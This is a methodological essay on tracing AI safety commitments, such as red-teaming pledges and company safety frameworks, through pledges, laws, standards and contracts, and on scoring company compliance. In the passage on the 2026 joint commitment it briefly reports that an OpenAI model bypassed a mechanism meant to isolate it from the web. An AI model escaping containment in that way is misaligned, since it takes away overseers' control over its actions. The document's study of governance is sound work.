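# Tracing AI safety commitments through documents: what the method shows and where it fails

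## Safety commitments, the documents that carry them and the ways to study them

A safety commitment is a written statement that an organisation will do, or not do, something to reduce the risks of an AI system. Companies that build AI make most of these commitments, often jointly and with a government as host. What happens next depends largely on other institutions. A legislature may turn the commitment into a legal duty, a standards committee may turn it into a test procedure, and a government department may write it into its terms for buying software. It is also possible that no institution acts on it. When one does, it usually produces a document, so a researcher can try to find out what became of the commitment by tracing these documents.

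### One promise in several versions

In July 2023 seven companies promised the US government "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system, using company staff or outsiders, to find out what harm it could do. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces the full text. The White House also issued a fact sheet, which AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, preserves as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The fact sheet describes the promise as security testing of the companies' "AI systems before their release", partly by independent experts. But the full text covers only major public releases of generative models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model then on the market. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* points out that the companies did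 not explain how the results would affect a decision to release, or whether outside experts could attack the final version of a model or only an earlier one.

In the September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), issued two months later, companies commit to consider a list of dangers, such as weapons development and self-replication, only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This seems to loosen the July commitment, but another change tightens it for some companies. The July promise applied to models stronger than the industry's best, while the September one applies to models stronger than the company's own best. A firm well behind the leaders could therefore have released its strongest model yet without a red-team exercise under the July wording, but not under the September wording.

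By the Seoul summit in May 2024, the promise had become red-teaming "for severe and novel threats", according to the copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The clause no longer mentioned bias and discrimination, which were on the 2023 list of things to test for. In September 2026 six companies made a related promise to have an outside auditor or evaluator check the safeguards around a model, rather than attack the model as a red-teamer would. The auditor would assess whether the companies' safety controls "are operating as intended", a phrase that Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes from the signed document.

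A language genealogy is a dated record, like this one, of how the wording of one idea changes from document to document. One weakness is that the wording doesn't prove that the drafters of 2026 consulted the 2023 text.

### What each institution does with a commitment

The red-teaming promise might also appear in documents other than joint pledges. Companies publish safety frameworks, which are policies that list dangerous capabilities, the tests for them and the safeguards required if a model has them. They also publish a system card with a new model, which reports its tests, risks and safeguards. A company could state in its framework when outsiders will attack a model, and report in the system card what they found.

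Legislatures and regulators can go further by compelling companies to act. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, for instance, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Standards bodies work on definitions and procedures, so that "external red-teaming" might come to mean a particular test by a particular kind of tester. The companies that signed the 2023 commitments expected some of this. The American National Standards Institute, which coordinates US standards work, put their pledge to work with standards bodies in the subheading of its announcement, *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023). In the full text, that pledge concerns the labelling of AI-generated sound and images. For safety more broadly, the companies promised to join a forum that would develop and adopt shared standards, and gave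 a risk management framework from NIST, a US government agency, as an example.

Public buyers can apply pressure in a different way, by asking bidders for evidence, putting conditions in the contract, or buying elsewhere. But a buyer who demands an audit needs an auditor and criteria for the audit. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, raised a similar problem with a federal framework that OpenAI had proposed. The framework listed third-party audits and a procurement gate, a condition on selling to government, without stating the earlier steps that both depended on in practice.

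The legal force of these documents varies a good deal.

| Document | Who writes it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Joint or summit pledge | Companies, usually with a government or other host | None of its own |
| Safety framework or other company policy | The company, which can also rewrite it | None of its own, unless a law obliges the company to publish or follow it. A misleading public statement can still expose the company to claims under consumer or securities law |
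| Statute or regulation | A legislature or public authority | Binding. Regulators or courts can impose penalties |
| Technical standard | A committee of experts, many from industry | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it. A European harmonised standard gives those who follow it a legal presumption of compliance once the EU has officially cited it |
| Public contract | A public buyer and a supplier | Binding on the two parties, who can enforce it against each other |
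| System card | The company | Usually none of its own, though some laws require reports of this kind. It can serve as evidence of what the company tested and knew |

Pledges are hard to classify, even for archivists. AGORA lists the 2023 pledge as "enacted" and the Seoul pledge as "proposed", although no legislature voted on either.

### Four joint pledges

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the White House commitments in July 2023. Others joined later, and researchers have since scored sixteen companies on how well they kept the commitments. The eight promises included red-teaming, sharing information about risks, protecting the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained system), rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and helping users recognise AI-generated audio and video. The companies also promised to report publicly on what their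 models can and cannot do, prioritise research on societal risks, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change. The pledge itself provides no means of enforcement. The companies intended it to last until regulation covered "substantially the same issues".

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed on 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced sixteen signatories. All seven companies from the original White House pledge signed, along with IBM and xAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, the Technology Innovation Institute and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The update log of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows additions on 7 February 2025, and MLex (2025), a regulatory news service,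 identified the new signatories as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a risk becomes intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below them.

That is the most checkable of the four pledges, since it sets a deadline for a specific deliverable, and the signatories accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. But the companies set the thresholds and judge the remaining risk themselves. They may change their approach if they publish their reasons, and they may withhold commercially sensitive details where disclosure would do disproportionate harm. No outside body can penalise a company that misses the deadline.

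On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with leaders of six companies: Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), the chip maker Nvidia (Jensen Huang), OpenAI (Greg Brockman) and xAI (Elon Musk). The companies promised four layers of control: monitoring of their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team with the power to check that the monitoring works, an independent auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the whole arrangement. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody announced a mechanism to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding'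 safety commitments*).

Press accounts of this document differ in ways that matter for tracing it. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, gave it another name, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and described its contents as recommendations, while Free Press Journal described them as requirements. Free Press Journal quotes a promise that models will not enter technical systems "in unintended ways", but Duball's article has "in intended ways", which reverses the meaning. This is surely a slip, but a researcher who relied on Duball's article alone would repeat it. Deutscher also noted that the signatories had already adopted several of the practices, and that such controls sometimes fail: an OpenAI model had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web before the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

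The Dumfries House Principles are the newest of the four and the hardest to count as a commitment. King Charles convened AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private policy discussions, published the result on 4 December. The ten principles (Constantin, 2026, *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*) call for AI to serve people and the environment, for its benefits to be shared fairly, and for humans to remain responsible for the decisions with the gravest consequences (The Straits Times, 2026, *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI*). The charity's launch statement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (Ditchley Foundation, 2026), adds "prudence at the frontier" and disclaims any aim of prescribing a regulatory system.

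Sources disagree about whether companies signed the principles. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) relies on the BBC to list Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories, while *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the principles have no list of signatories and no enforcement mechanism. The Ditchley Foundation, which published the principles, mentioned only people who had helped to develop them, some of whom came from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. In the same statement, George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with national governments, welcomed the principles, but that is not a commitment to follow them. The publisher's wording deserves more weight than a second-hand report, and under that wording no company has clearly promised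 anything.

### How researchers study a commitment

Soon after the Seoul announcement, the forum post *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* complained that people "pay almost no attention" to the content of company safety policies or whether companies follow them. There are several ways to study the policies and companies' compliance with them, and they produce different data.

In a survey, a researcher asks many people the same fixed questions and gets numbers, such as the share of safety staff who say that a red-team finding has ever delayed a release at their company. In an interview study, the researcher asks fewer people open questions and talks with them at greater length. The answers contain reasons, memories and disagreements, along with some self-justification. In participant observation, the researcher spends weeks or months in the setting, sitting in meetings, perhaps doing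 some of the work, and writing field notes. The notes record what people did, including matters too routine or embarrassing for anyone to bring up in an interview.

Document tracing means following a text, and the texts it cites or leads to, to see how people write, change, use or drop it. It yields dated versions, edits, citations and sometimes the names of drafters, as well as gaps where the researcher expected a document and found none. Some relevant documents are not public. Researchers can get some government files through a freedom of information request, which is a legal demand for records held by a public body, but companies and private standards bodies generally do not have to answer one.

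Ethnography is the study of how a group works through long, close attention to its practices in their setting. Ethnographers usually combine observation with interviews and documents, and those who study bureaucracies treat the documents as a subject in their own right. Other researchers look for evidence that a company's conduct matches its published promises. A third group puts little trust in documents of any kind and prefers to interview and observe the people involved.

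No published study appears to have followed one AI safety commitment ethnographically through a company, a regulator, a standards committee and a public buyer. The evidence on AI consists of partial traces by journalists, evaluators and campaign groups. Full-length studies of how institutions handle their own documents come from other fields.

### Uptake and stall

Uptake occurs when a later document or recorded decision restates, requires or acts on a commitment. A stall occurs when a commitment reaches an institution but the researcher finds no later document or decision there that acts on it. To apply either term, the researcher has to specify the commitment, the institution, the records to search and the date the search ends.

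Restating a commitment is the easiest form of uptake. The Seoul signatories affirmed the 2023 White House promises almost item by item, which shows that the drafters carried the list forward but not that any laboratory changed its practice. Uptake must also come after the commitment. In *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI reported its progress on the pledges it had made at Seoul and at the earlier summit at Bletchley Park in England, beginning with a safety framework it had published in December 2023, five months before Seoul. Only the update can count as uptake of the Seoul pledge, because the framework came before the pledge. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, dates the first such policies to September 2023 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The Seoul commitments therefore partly recorded what some leading firms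 were already doing, and their effect should be easier to detect among firms that had no framework in May 2024.

Some of those firms are the clearest examples of stalled commitments. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR counted published frameworks from twelve of the twenty companies that had agreed to produce one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The remaining two, IBM and Samsung, are harder to code. IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices but published no framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. A researcher who accepts any response would record uptake for both, while one who applies the Seoul wording would record a stall for IBM and would have to read Samsung's framework closely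 before deciding.

A missing document can also mislead. At Bletchley in November 2023, four developers agreed to let the British government's AI safety institute test their systems before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). A journalist had to establish this because companies and governments arrange such access privately and need not publish anything when it begins. A researcher with only public documents would have found no record either way. Researchers can also make the opposite error. A system card with a long section on red-teaming counts as uptake because it is a later document that acts on the 2023 promise, yet the company may have settled the release date before the testers started. The question is which method can distinguish uptake from stall in such cases: following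 the documents, checking conduct against them, or interviewing and observing the people who made the decisions.

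## The case for following documents from one institution to the next

Researchers who follow documents would approach these doubtful cases by finding out what people did with the text next. They would check whether anyone cited the testers' report in a decision about the release date, or whether an official ever applied the rule after a regulator copied the promise into it. On this view, signing a commitment achieves little by itself. It has an effect when, for example, a manager copies the words into a checklist or a buyer attaches them to a contract. If it never has an effect, the commitment is what the scholar Sara Ahmed calls a non-performative, a statement that does not bring about what it names. Each use of the text tends to leave another document, which the researcher can look for.

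The anthropologist Matthew Hull (2012) concluded in *Documents and Bureaucracy*, a survey of research on the subject, that documents help to create an organisation's rules, its knowledge and even the organisation itself. They also record decisions made elsewhere, which is how most readers treat them. In a large organisation, most people never see one another at work, so they learn what others have done, and what they must do themselves, from forms, reports and sign-offs. If Hull is right, a researcher who reads this paperwork closely is observing part of the organisation's work directly.

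### Acting through paper

The English East India Company, a trading corporation that later governed much of India, was unusually explicit that an employee's act counted as the Company's only if a piece of paper connected the two. *Government of Paper* (Hull, 2012) describes the standing orders of 1621 that set out this rule. An employee who paid out cash without a warrant had to reimburse the Company. If goods changed hands without a receipt, the Company treated them as still in its possession. Even ships' cooks had to produce receipts or repay their funds. Every document also needed a second one, written by a different person, to confirm it.

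AI companies presumably give their staff more latitude, but the orders suggest where to look for the effect of a promise. Suppose a company has promised outside red-teaming, and nobody can release a model until the red-team report is entered on the release form. The form then enforces the promise. If staff can complete every form without such a report, the promise depends on somebody remembering it and being willing to delay the release.

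The Company's later history shows that a minor form can have large consequences. The Company had long paid the rulers of Bengal a yearly lump sum to export its goods duty-free. In 1717 it persuaded the Mughal emperor to let it issue the passes that exempted particular shipments from customs duty. According to Hull, the emperor probably thought of this as a new way to administer the old arrangement. But Company officials were soon issuing passes for their own private trade and selling them to other merchants, and the government lost the revenue. The dispute ended in war. A researcher who compared only the policy before and after 1717 would have found duty-free export in both periods and missed the important change in who could fill in the pass. Any promise of outside testing raises a similar question about who decides whether a tester counts as an outsider.

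The Canadian sociologist Dorothy Smith gave the fullest account of how texts organise work at a distance. She founded institutional ethnography, which starts from people's everyday work and traces how texts tie it to decisions that others make elsewhere. In *Texts and the ontology of organizations and institutions* (2001), she objected that sociologists' usual terms, such as "organisation" and "information", hide the people involved. She proposed studying texts in action instead: someone does something and writes it down, and somebody else, perhaps in another country a year later, reads the text and acts on it. *Working with Dorothy Smith*, a page from the Whites Writing Whiteness research project on letters, calls this the "act-text-act" sequence and finds it in correspondence too. Because every office can receive the same text, a head office can use it to direct work it never sees. *Institutional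 Ethnography, Critical Discourse Analysis, and the Discursive Coordination of Organizational Activity* (2017) notes that researchers in education and health have taken up the approach, often to show how texts bring local practice into line with official policy.

In Smith's approach, the template for a test report is at least as interesting as the safety commitment itself. A contractor who red-teams a model fills in a report under headings that someone at the company wrote. If the contractor finds a danger that fits under none of them, he or she may put it in a covering email, and the manager who approves the release may read only the report. For Smith, a researcher can study the effect of a sentence in a published policy only after finding someone who read it and learning what that reader did.

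### What the field studies found

Hull did fieldwork in Islamabad between 1996 and 1998, mostly on the Capital Development Authority, which plans and runs Pakistan's capital. Islamabad is a planned city, so he expected to find planners working from comprehensive documents, and he spent several frustrating months looking for those documents. The original planner's reports sat in a library bookcase, away from the main offices, and almost nobody consulted them. The official who managed the staff housing, perhaps twenty thousand units, had no full list of it. Nobody had compiled the decisions of the authority's board, which were scattered through individual case files.

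Residents and officials still shaped the city every day through much more ordinary documents. A driver who had built a small house showed Hull a thick folder that duplicated the authority's file on the house, which it had never let him see. He told the story of the house one document at a time, from the transfer certificate for the land to the completion certificate that allowed him to move in. A company's safety framework could be like the master plan in the bookcase, with the real decisions recorded in release tickets and exception requests. A researcher who only compared editions of the framework would then miss those decisions.

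Hull (2003) also reports, in *The file*, that handwriting and signatures showed insiders exactly who had written every word in a file, although official prose looks anonymous from outside. This worried officials, since a later government might use a note against its author. "Files are timebombs," one told him. They protected themselves by circulating files so that colleagues would add their own notes, until the decision belonged to the group and colleagues often did not hold the original author responsible. This gave some officials job security and covered illegal dealings for others. A list of names on a document is therefore ambiguous evidence. Nine signatures on a decision to release a model might mean that nine people checked the test results, or that no one wanted to be solely responsible for the decision.

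Annelise Riles, an anthropologist and legal scholar, studied documents that several parties negotiate, which is how most joint pledges come about. She followed women from Fiji who took part in the 1995 United Nations conference on women in Beijing. Maurer (2003), in a review of Riles's *The Network Inside Out*, explains how the delegates drafted. Anyone could add any wording in square brackets, so the draft grew long and messy as alternatives accumulated. To finish the document, the delegates removed the brackets, which left a "clean" text. They paid close attention to how often words such as "women" and "gender" appeared, to rhythm, and to quoting smoothly from texts that governments had already agreed. Hull's survey summarises Riles's view that negotiators judged their success by "the aesthetics of logic and language" more than by whether the text conveyed what they wanted.

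This is a good reason to look for drafts. Readers cannot tell from the published Seoul text, for instance, whether a delegation fought to remove bias and discrimination from the red-teaming promise or nobody raised the matter, but they might be able to tell from a draft with brackets. Riles's finding also poses a problem for tracing wording. If delegates reuse an agreed phrase because it is agreed, its survival over several documents is weak evidence that anyone still cares about its content.

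Neither researcher worked from documents alone. Hull spent long periods in offices and talked to the people who wrote the files. Riles recalled in Times Higher Education that she knew about conference documents before she went to Fiji, but could study them as a subject only after working with people to whom they mattered. Both cases support the claim that documents have large effects in institutions, but they give less support to the idea that an outsider could work out those effects from a collection of PDFs.

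Other studies in Hull's survey suggest that a document's effect can differ from its stated purpose. Richard Harper followed the "careers" of documents at the International Monetary Fund and found that staff used them more to settle on a shared meaning than to pass on information. Research on offshore finance found that new identity checks slowed company registration, but the paperwork mainly proved that somebody had taken reasonable steps and did not accurately identify the owners. An AI audit requirement could similarly delay releases without finding many faults. Hull also warns against assuming that an organisation works as its paperwork implies. Files take irregular routes, and officials can end up knowing less when rules demand too many documents.

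### Following a text between places

Kristin Asdal and Hilde Reinertsen, who study science and technology at the University of Oslo, offer a method that is easier to apply elsewhere. Their part of *Government Analytics Using Anthropological Methods*, a chapter by Hoag, Heyman and colleagues, sets out six concepts for analysing documents and illustrates them with the COVID-19 pandemic. The questions in the last column below apply the concepts to AI.

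| Concept | What the researcher examines | A question about a safety commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Where people keep and use the document, and the document itself as a place where they negotiate facts and decisions | Does the safety framework appear only on the company's website, or also in the system staff use to approve releases? |
| Tools | What people do with it. Colour-coded maps, for instance, determined who could travel during the pandemic | Can a safety team stop a release by citing it? |
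| Work | The labour of writing, editing and circulating it, such as preparing weekly infection reports | Who drafts the system card, and how long do they have? |
| Texts | Genre, style, layout and intended reader. Quarantine rules, for example, drew criticism for being easy to misread | Did the drafters write the clause for engineers, lawyers or the press? |
| Issues | How the document changes the problem it describes, for example by presenting the virus as under control | Does the clause treat red-teaming as a matter of national security, of fairness or of both? |
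| Movements | How it travels between offices and the public, and comes back for revision | Which institution received it next, and what did that institution send back? |

Asdal and Reinertsen acknowledge that the six concepts overlap, and they do not expect all of them to matter equally in every study. They use the pandemic as an illustration, which shows what the concepts draw attention to but does not test whether they lead to correct conclusions. In practice, the concepts are probably most useful for reminding researchers who are comparing wording that they should also ask about the work and the movements.

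Much of this work now leaves digital traces. Stuart Geiger and David Ribes, who developed "trace ethnography" around 2010, used logs and revision histories to reconstruct how Wikipedia's editors dealt with vandals. An editor who reversed a damaging change left a standard warning on the offender's page. Each later editor who caught the same account, often a stranger to the previous one, saw the earlier warning and left a sterner one, until an administrator blocked the account. Anyone can look up this example of Smith's sequence and see when each step happened. But a log entry means little to someone who does not know the tools and customs behind it, so Geiger and Ribes combined the logs with experience of taking part. In AI governance, the nearest equivalents are public code repositories, the update logs of government web pages and archived copies of company policies.

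Geographers who study how cities copy one another's policies face a problem closer to that of AI commitments, because the policies they study aren't confined to one place. In *Follow the policy*, Peck and Theodore (2012) propose a "distended" case study, covering the places and networks through which a fast-moving policy travels. In *Assembling urbanism*, McCann and Ward borrow the term "studying through" from anthropology to describe tracing a policy from its source to the people it affects, through organisations whose members may never have met and may not share values. The researcher can work forwards from the origin or backwards from where the policy arrived.

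McCann and Ward's example is the business improvement district, an area where local businesses pay an extra levy for services such as street cleaning. The policy changed between leaving Toronto in 1970 and reaching the United Kingdom in 2001, but it kept its name. A policy can also be renamed while its content stays the same, and a keyword search would then miss it. McCann and Ward also follow people, such as consultants who sell a model from city to city, and find that much of the exchange happens at conferences, on site visits and in hotel bars. AI policy specialists also move between companies, government institutes and standards committees. When one of them takes an idea to a new job, there may be no citation.

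### Ethnographic document analysis

Until recently, this field had many fine studies but few instructions for newcomers. In August 2025, the anthropologists Trundle and Phillips published *Ethnographic document analysis*, a guide that covers a project from the first question to the final write-up. It works for studies that use documents alone or combine them with interviews and observation.

The method begins with an open question. A bad question would be how effectively a hospital meets the needs of kidney outpatients, as measured by satisfaction and clinical results, because whoever asks it has already decided what care is and where it takes place. A better starting question is how the hospital and the patients interact through documents. For AI, "Did the 2023 promise make companies test their models more?" has a similar defect. "What did people in these institutions do with the promise?"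 allows for unexpected answers, such as that sales staff used it more than engineers did.

The sample then snowballs as the researcher follows mentions of one document in another. The search terms also change as the researcher learns the words people use in each setting. Trundle and Phillips prefer a small set of documents, or a small core within a larger set, because they expect the researcher to read each one many times. They rarely count words or fix a list of codes in advance, and they start the analysis while still collecting documents.

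They name eight areas of attention. One is complexity, or contradictions within a document or between several. A series of health ministry reports in Fiji, for example, explains diabetes through lifestyle choices, its cost to the economy and verses from the Bible. Another is narrative, the story a document tells about how a problem arose and what should happen next. The researcher also writes thickly descriptive notes, which preserve long passages and odd details rather than reducing them to themes.

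The fourth area is silence and absence. Trundle sat with a veteran of the British nuclear tests in the Pacific who was going through old planning papers. The papers contained almost nothing on the safety of the Indigenous people living nearby, and the veteran had underlined the one brief mention. The fifth area, aesthetics, covers form and layout, which can determine what a writer is able to say. In Gaza under British and Egyptian rule, police reports had room for almost any detail, while the polite conventions of official letters kept officials from arguing openly about policy. The sixth area, tone and mood, covers the attitude a text conveys, including the neutral voice that makes an official document seem to have no author.

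The remaining two areas matter most for tracing a commitment. One is the language genealogy, which Trundle and Phillips illustrate with an invented group of residents worried about their water. As the complaint passes through successive documents, technical and legal talk of "claims" replaces the residents' own account of harm. The other is the social life of a document, the history of where it went and what people did with it. Phillips came across an example while studying mine workers who blamed their injuries on chemical fumes. Their employer had once commissioned a report on whether the site was suitable, but told the workers' lawyers that it had been lost or destroyed long ago. A junior manager among the claimants then found it in the pile of books propping up his computer. The report warned that certain weather would carry toxic fumes to workers and neighbours, and it became central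 evidence in the case. If he had not found it, researchers studying the available documents would have seen no sign that the company knew about the danger.

The guide is too new to have much of a track record, and it offers examples from earlier fieldwork rather than a test of its method against another. Researchers are still developing this kind of guidance. *Document analysis* (2026), a later article in the same journal, proposes an approach to legal and authoritative texts and notes that social scientists have shown little interest in the documents of legal institutions.

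### A procedure for one safety commitment

The steps below adapt these methods to a single commitment and add a fixed way of coding each version. Trundle and Phillips would probably see the coding as a supplement to close reading.

1. Choose one clause. A whole pledge contains too many promises to follow at once. Copy the exact words, with the date and the names of those who issued them, and write an open question about what people did with the clause. It is best to choose before knowing how the story ends, because clauses that left a long trail are the easiest to notice.

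2. Collect the versions. These include drafts, official summaries, translations and archived web pages. Save a copy of each, since companies can edit or remove their pages. Keep summaries, such as the White House fact sheet of 2023, apart from full texts. Then put the versions in date order and mark every changed word. This is the start of the language genealogy.

3. Follow citations both ways. Work backwards to the texts that the clause quotes or relies on, and forwards to those that mention it. Search for the idea under other names too, because a standards committee may write "independent evaluation" where a pledge had "red-teaming". Software can find shared wording quickly. For each link, note whether it rests on a citation, a participant's statement or mere resemblance.

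4. Record who handled each text. Note who drafted it, who could change it, who signed it and who received it, using job titles where names are not available. Keep a separate note of who had the power to refuse, since the people who signed may not have been the ones who decided.

5. Code each version. Write down who must act, the verb, the condition, the proof required and the consequence of failure. Where a part is missing, enter "none", so that a gap in the text does not look like an oversight by the coder. If a sentence contains two verbs of different strength, code both.

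6. Log the silences. For each institution, list the documents that ought to exist if people there had acted on the clause. Record where and when you searched, and whether the document was absent, closed to the public or available but silent on the matter. Note as well which people a text leaves out, such as the contractors who do the testing.

7. Decide when to stop. One sensible point is when new documents only repeat links and wording already in the log. Another is when the trail enters records that nobody outside can get. Time and money may run out earlier. Write down which of these happened, fix the end date, and only then code each institution as uptake or stall.

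The fifth step depends on small differences in wording. A company that says it "will consider testing" can keep its promise without running any tests, unlike one that says it "will test". In technical standards, "shall" normally marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Conditions matter too, because a phrase like "where appropriate" usually lets the party with the duty decide whether the duty applies.

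### An invented example

The company, law, standard and contract in this example are invented. A company called Larkfield signs a summit pledge, and over the next four years a researcher finds these sentences in five documents.

- Summit pledge, March of year 1: "Signatories will have outside experts attack their most capable models before release."
- Larkfield's safety framework, September of year 1: "Where a model may cross a high-risk threshold, we will seek input from external red-teamers before deployment, as appropriate."
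- State law, June of year 2: "A large developer shall publish, before it deploys a frontier model, a summary of any testing by third parties." Another section allows the regulator to fine a developer that does not publish.
- Technical standard, February of year 4: "The organisation should use testers independent of the development team and shall keep a record of their qualifications."
- Health ministry contract, October of year 4: "The Supplier shall deliver, within ten days of installation, a report by an independent tester whom the Buyer has approved." The ministry may hold back the final payment until it accepts the report.

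| Document | Who must act | Verb | Condition | Proof required | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Every signatory | Will have experts attack | Most capable models, before release | None | None |
| Framework | Larkfield | Will seek input | Model may cross a threshold, before deployment, "as appropriate" | None | None |
| Law | Large developers | Shall publish | Before deploying a frontier model, if a third party has tested it | Published summary | Fine for not publishing |
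| Standard | Organisations that claim to follow it | Should use; shall keep a record | Whenever they test under the standard | Record of the testers' qualifications | An auditor can refuse a certificate if the record is missing |
| Contract | Larkfield, as supplier | Shall deliver | Within ten days of installation | Report by an approved tester | Ministry holds back the final payment |

It is hard to say whether the commitment got stronger or weaker. The law adds proof and consequences, which were absent at first, but the promised act, an attack by outsiders before release, gradually drops out. Larkfield can obey the law without any outside testing, because the law's phrase "any testing" can mean none. The standard recommends testers who are independent of the development team, which could describe Larkfield employees from another department. The contract again requires a truly independent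 tester and ties money to that requirement, but it covers only one customer, and the tester might not report until the ministry is already using the model.

The researcher still has to establish how the documents are connected. Suppose the framework names the pledge, the standard lists the framework in its bibliography, and the contract cites the standard. Citations then link the contract back to the pledge. The law cites none of these documents, so only resemblance links it to the pledge. The law deals with outside testing but never requires it, so whether it counts as uptake or stall depends on how strict a rule the researcher adopts, as with IBM's response to the Seoul pledge.

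Now suppose the researcher obtains an earlier draft of the bill, in which developers "shall obtain and publish" an outside test. A marked-up copy shows that a committee clerk struck out "obtain and" two days after a trade association sent a letter asking for that change. The final text is the same as before, but the researcher now knows that the legislators dropped a duty to test that was in the draft, and has someone to ask why. The timing suggests that the association had some influence but doesn't prove it, because the committee might have decided before the letter arrived.

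### The objection that nobody could repeat the study

Critics of this method can point out that the sample depends on the researcher's judgement at nearly every step. Someone else would choose another clause, follow other references and stop somewhere else, and might reach a different conclusion, with no way to settle who was right. Snowballing also introduces a bias. Because it follows citations, it is more likely to find commitments that people took up than those they ignored. An enthusiastic researcher could follow a few impressive chains and believe that institutions generally take up each other's commitments.

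The method's defenders accept the premise. Trundle and Phillips write that records now multiply so fast that a complete collection is often impossible, and that rigour comes from reading a well-chosen set deeply and in context. They expect researchers to explain why they chose that set and whose voices it leaves out. Hoag and colleagues write that all analysis involves a trade-off between standard measures and a full picture, and they advise treating the initial research plan as provisional. For instance, a researcher who kept to a fixed sample of safety frameworks would never have found the clerk's marked-up bill. McCann and Ward go further and say that researchers partly assemble their own object of study, both when they decide what to follow and when they write it up.

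That argument supports some conclusions well and others poorly. One well-documented chain is enough to show that a legislature removed a duty to test, and another researcher can check it by reading the same documents. But hand-picked chains, however many, can't establish what share of safety commitments reach a contract. For that, a researcher would have to list the clauses in a defined set of pledges, draw some at random and trace each with equal effort, including those that seem to lead nowhere.

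Parts of the procedure are also easier to repeat than the critics suggest. Two people can code the same five sentences separately and compare their tables. Where they disagree, the clause itself may be ambiguous. A claim that a commitment stalled at a regulator is hard to challenge on its own, but the log of silences lists the registers searched, the terms used and the dates, so a sceptic can run the search again and perhaps find the missing document.

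## The case for checking companies against their published words

Other researchers care more about whether a company kept a commitment than about where the commitment later appeared. They treat the published words as a fixed standard, gather evidence of what the company did, and grade it on each promise. This seems fair to the company because it chose the words, or at least signed them, and got good publicity for doing so.

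Scoring every signatory on every clause also avoids the bias that comes from following citations, and it lets researchers compare companies. Anyone who doubts a score can look up the evidence and rescore the clause.

The public can also use the results, since journalists and procurement officers can read a table of scores but rarely have time for a year of fieldwork. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites Kogen's study of an older index, Ranking Digital Rights, which has scored telecommunications and technology companies on their respect for users' rights since 2015. Kogen studied the 2018 edition through internal documents and interviews with companies and civil society groups, and found that it gave social movements clear, newsworthy information they could use.

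### Thirty yes-or-no questions

Wang and her co-authors wanted to know whether sixteen companies had kept the eight promises in the 2023 White House pledge. The pledge did not specify what would count as keeping them, so they divided its text into 30 short excerpts, two to seven per promise, and turned each into a yes-or-no question. For the promise on red-teaming, for example, they asked whether the company's own staff attack its models, whether outsiders do, and whether the attacks cover all the dangers the pledge lists.

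The researchers made 480 scoring decisions across sixteen companies. They accepted only evidence that the companies had published by the end of 2024, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They began with each company's main documents, such as technical reports, policies and blog posts. They then asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, a standard question about each company and excerpt, and read the pages it found. Two researchers scored every item separately, each giving a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%), and the whole team discussed the rest until it reached agreement. The team also refined its criteria during scoring as disagreements came up.

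OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which joined the pledge a year after the first signatories, came last with 13%. The average was 52% in the version Wang and colleagues published in October 2025 and 53% in the preprint. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Companies that signed in July 2023 also scored much higher than those that signed in September. These firms may publish more about their models, so neither comparison shows that joining the forum or signing early made a company more careful.

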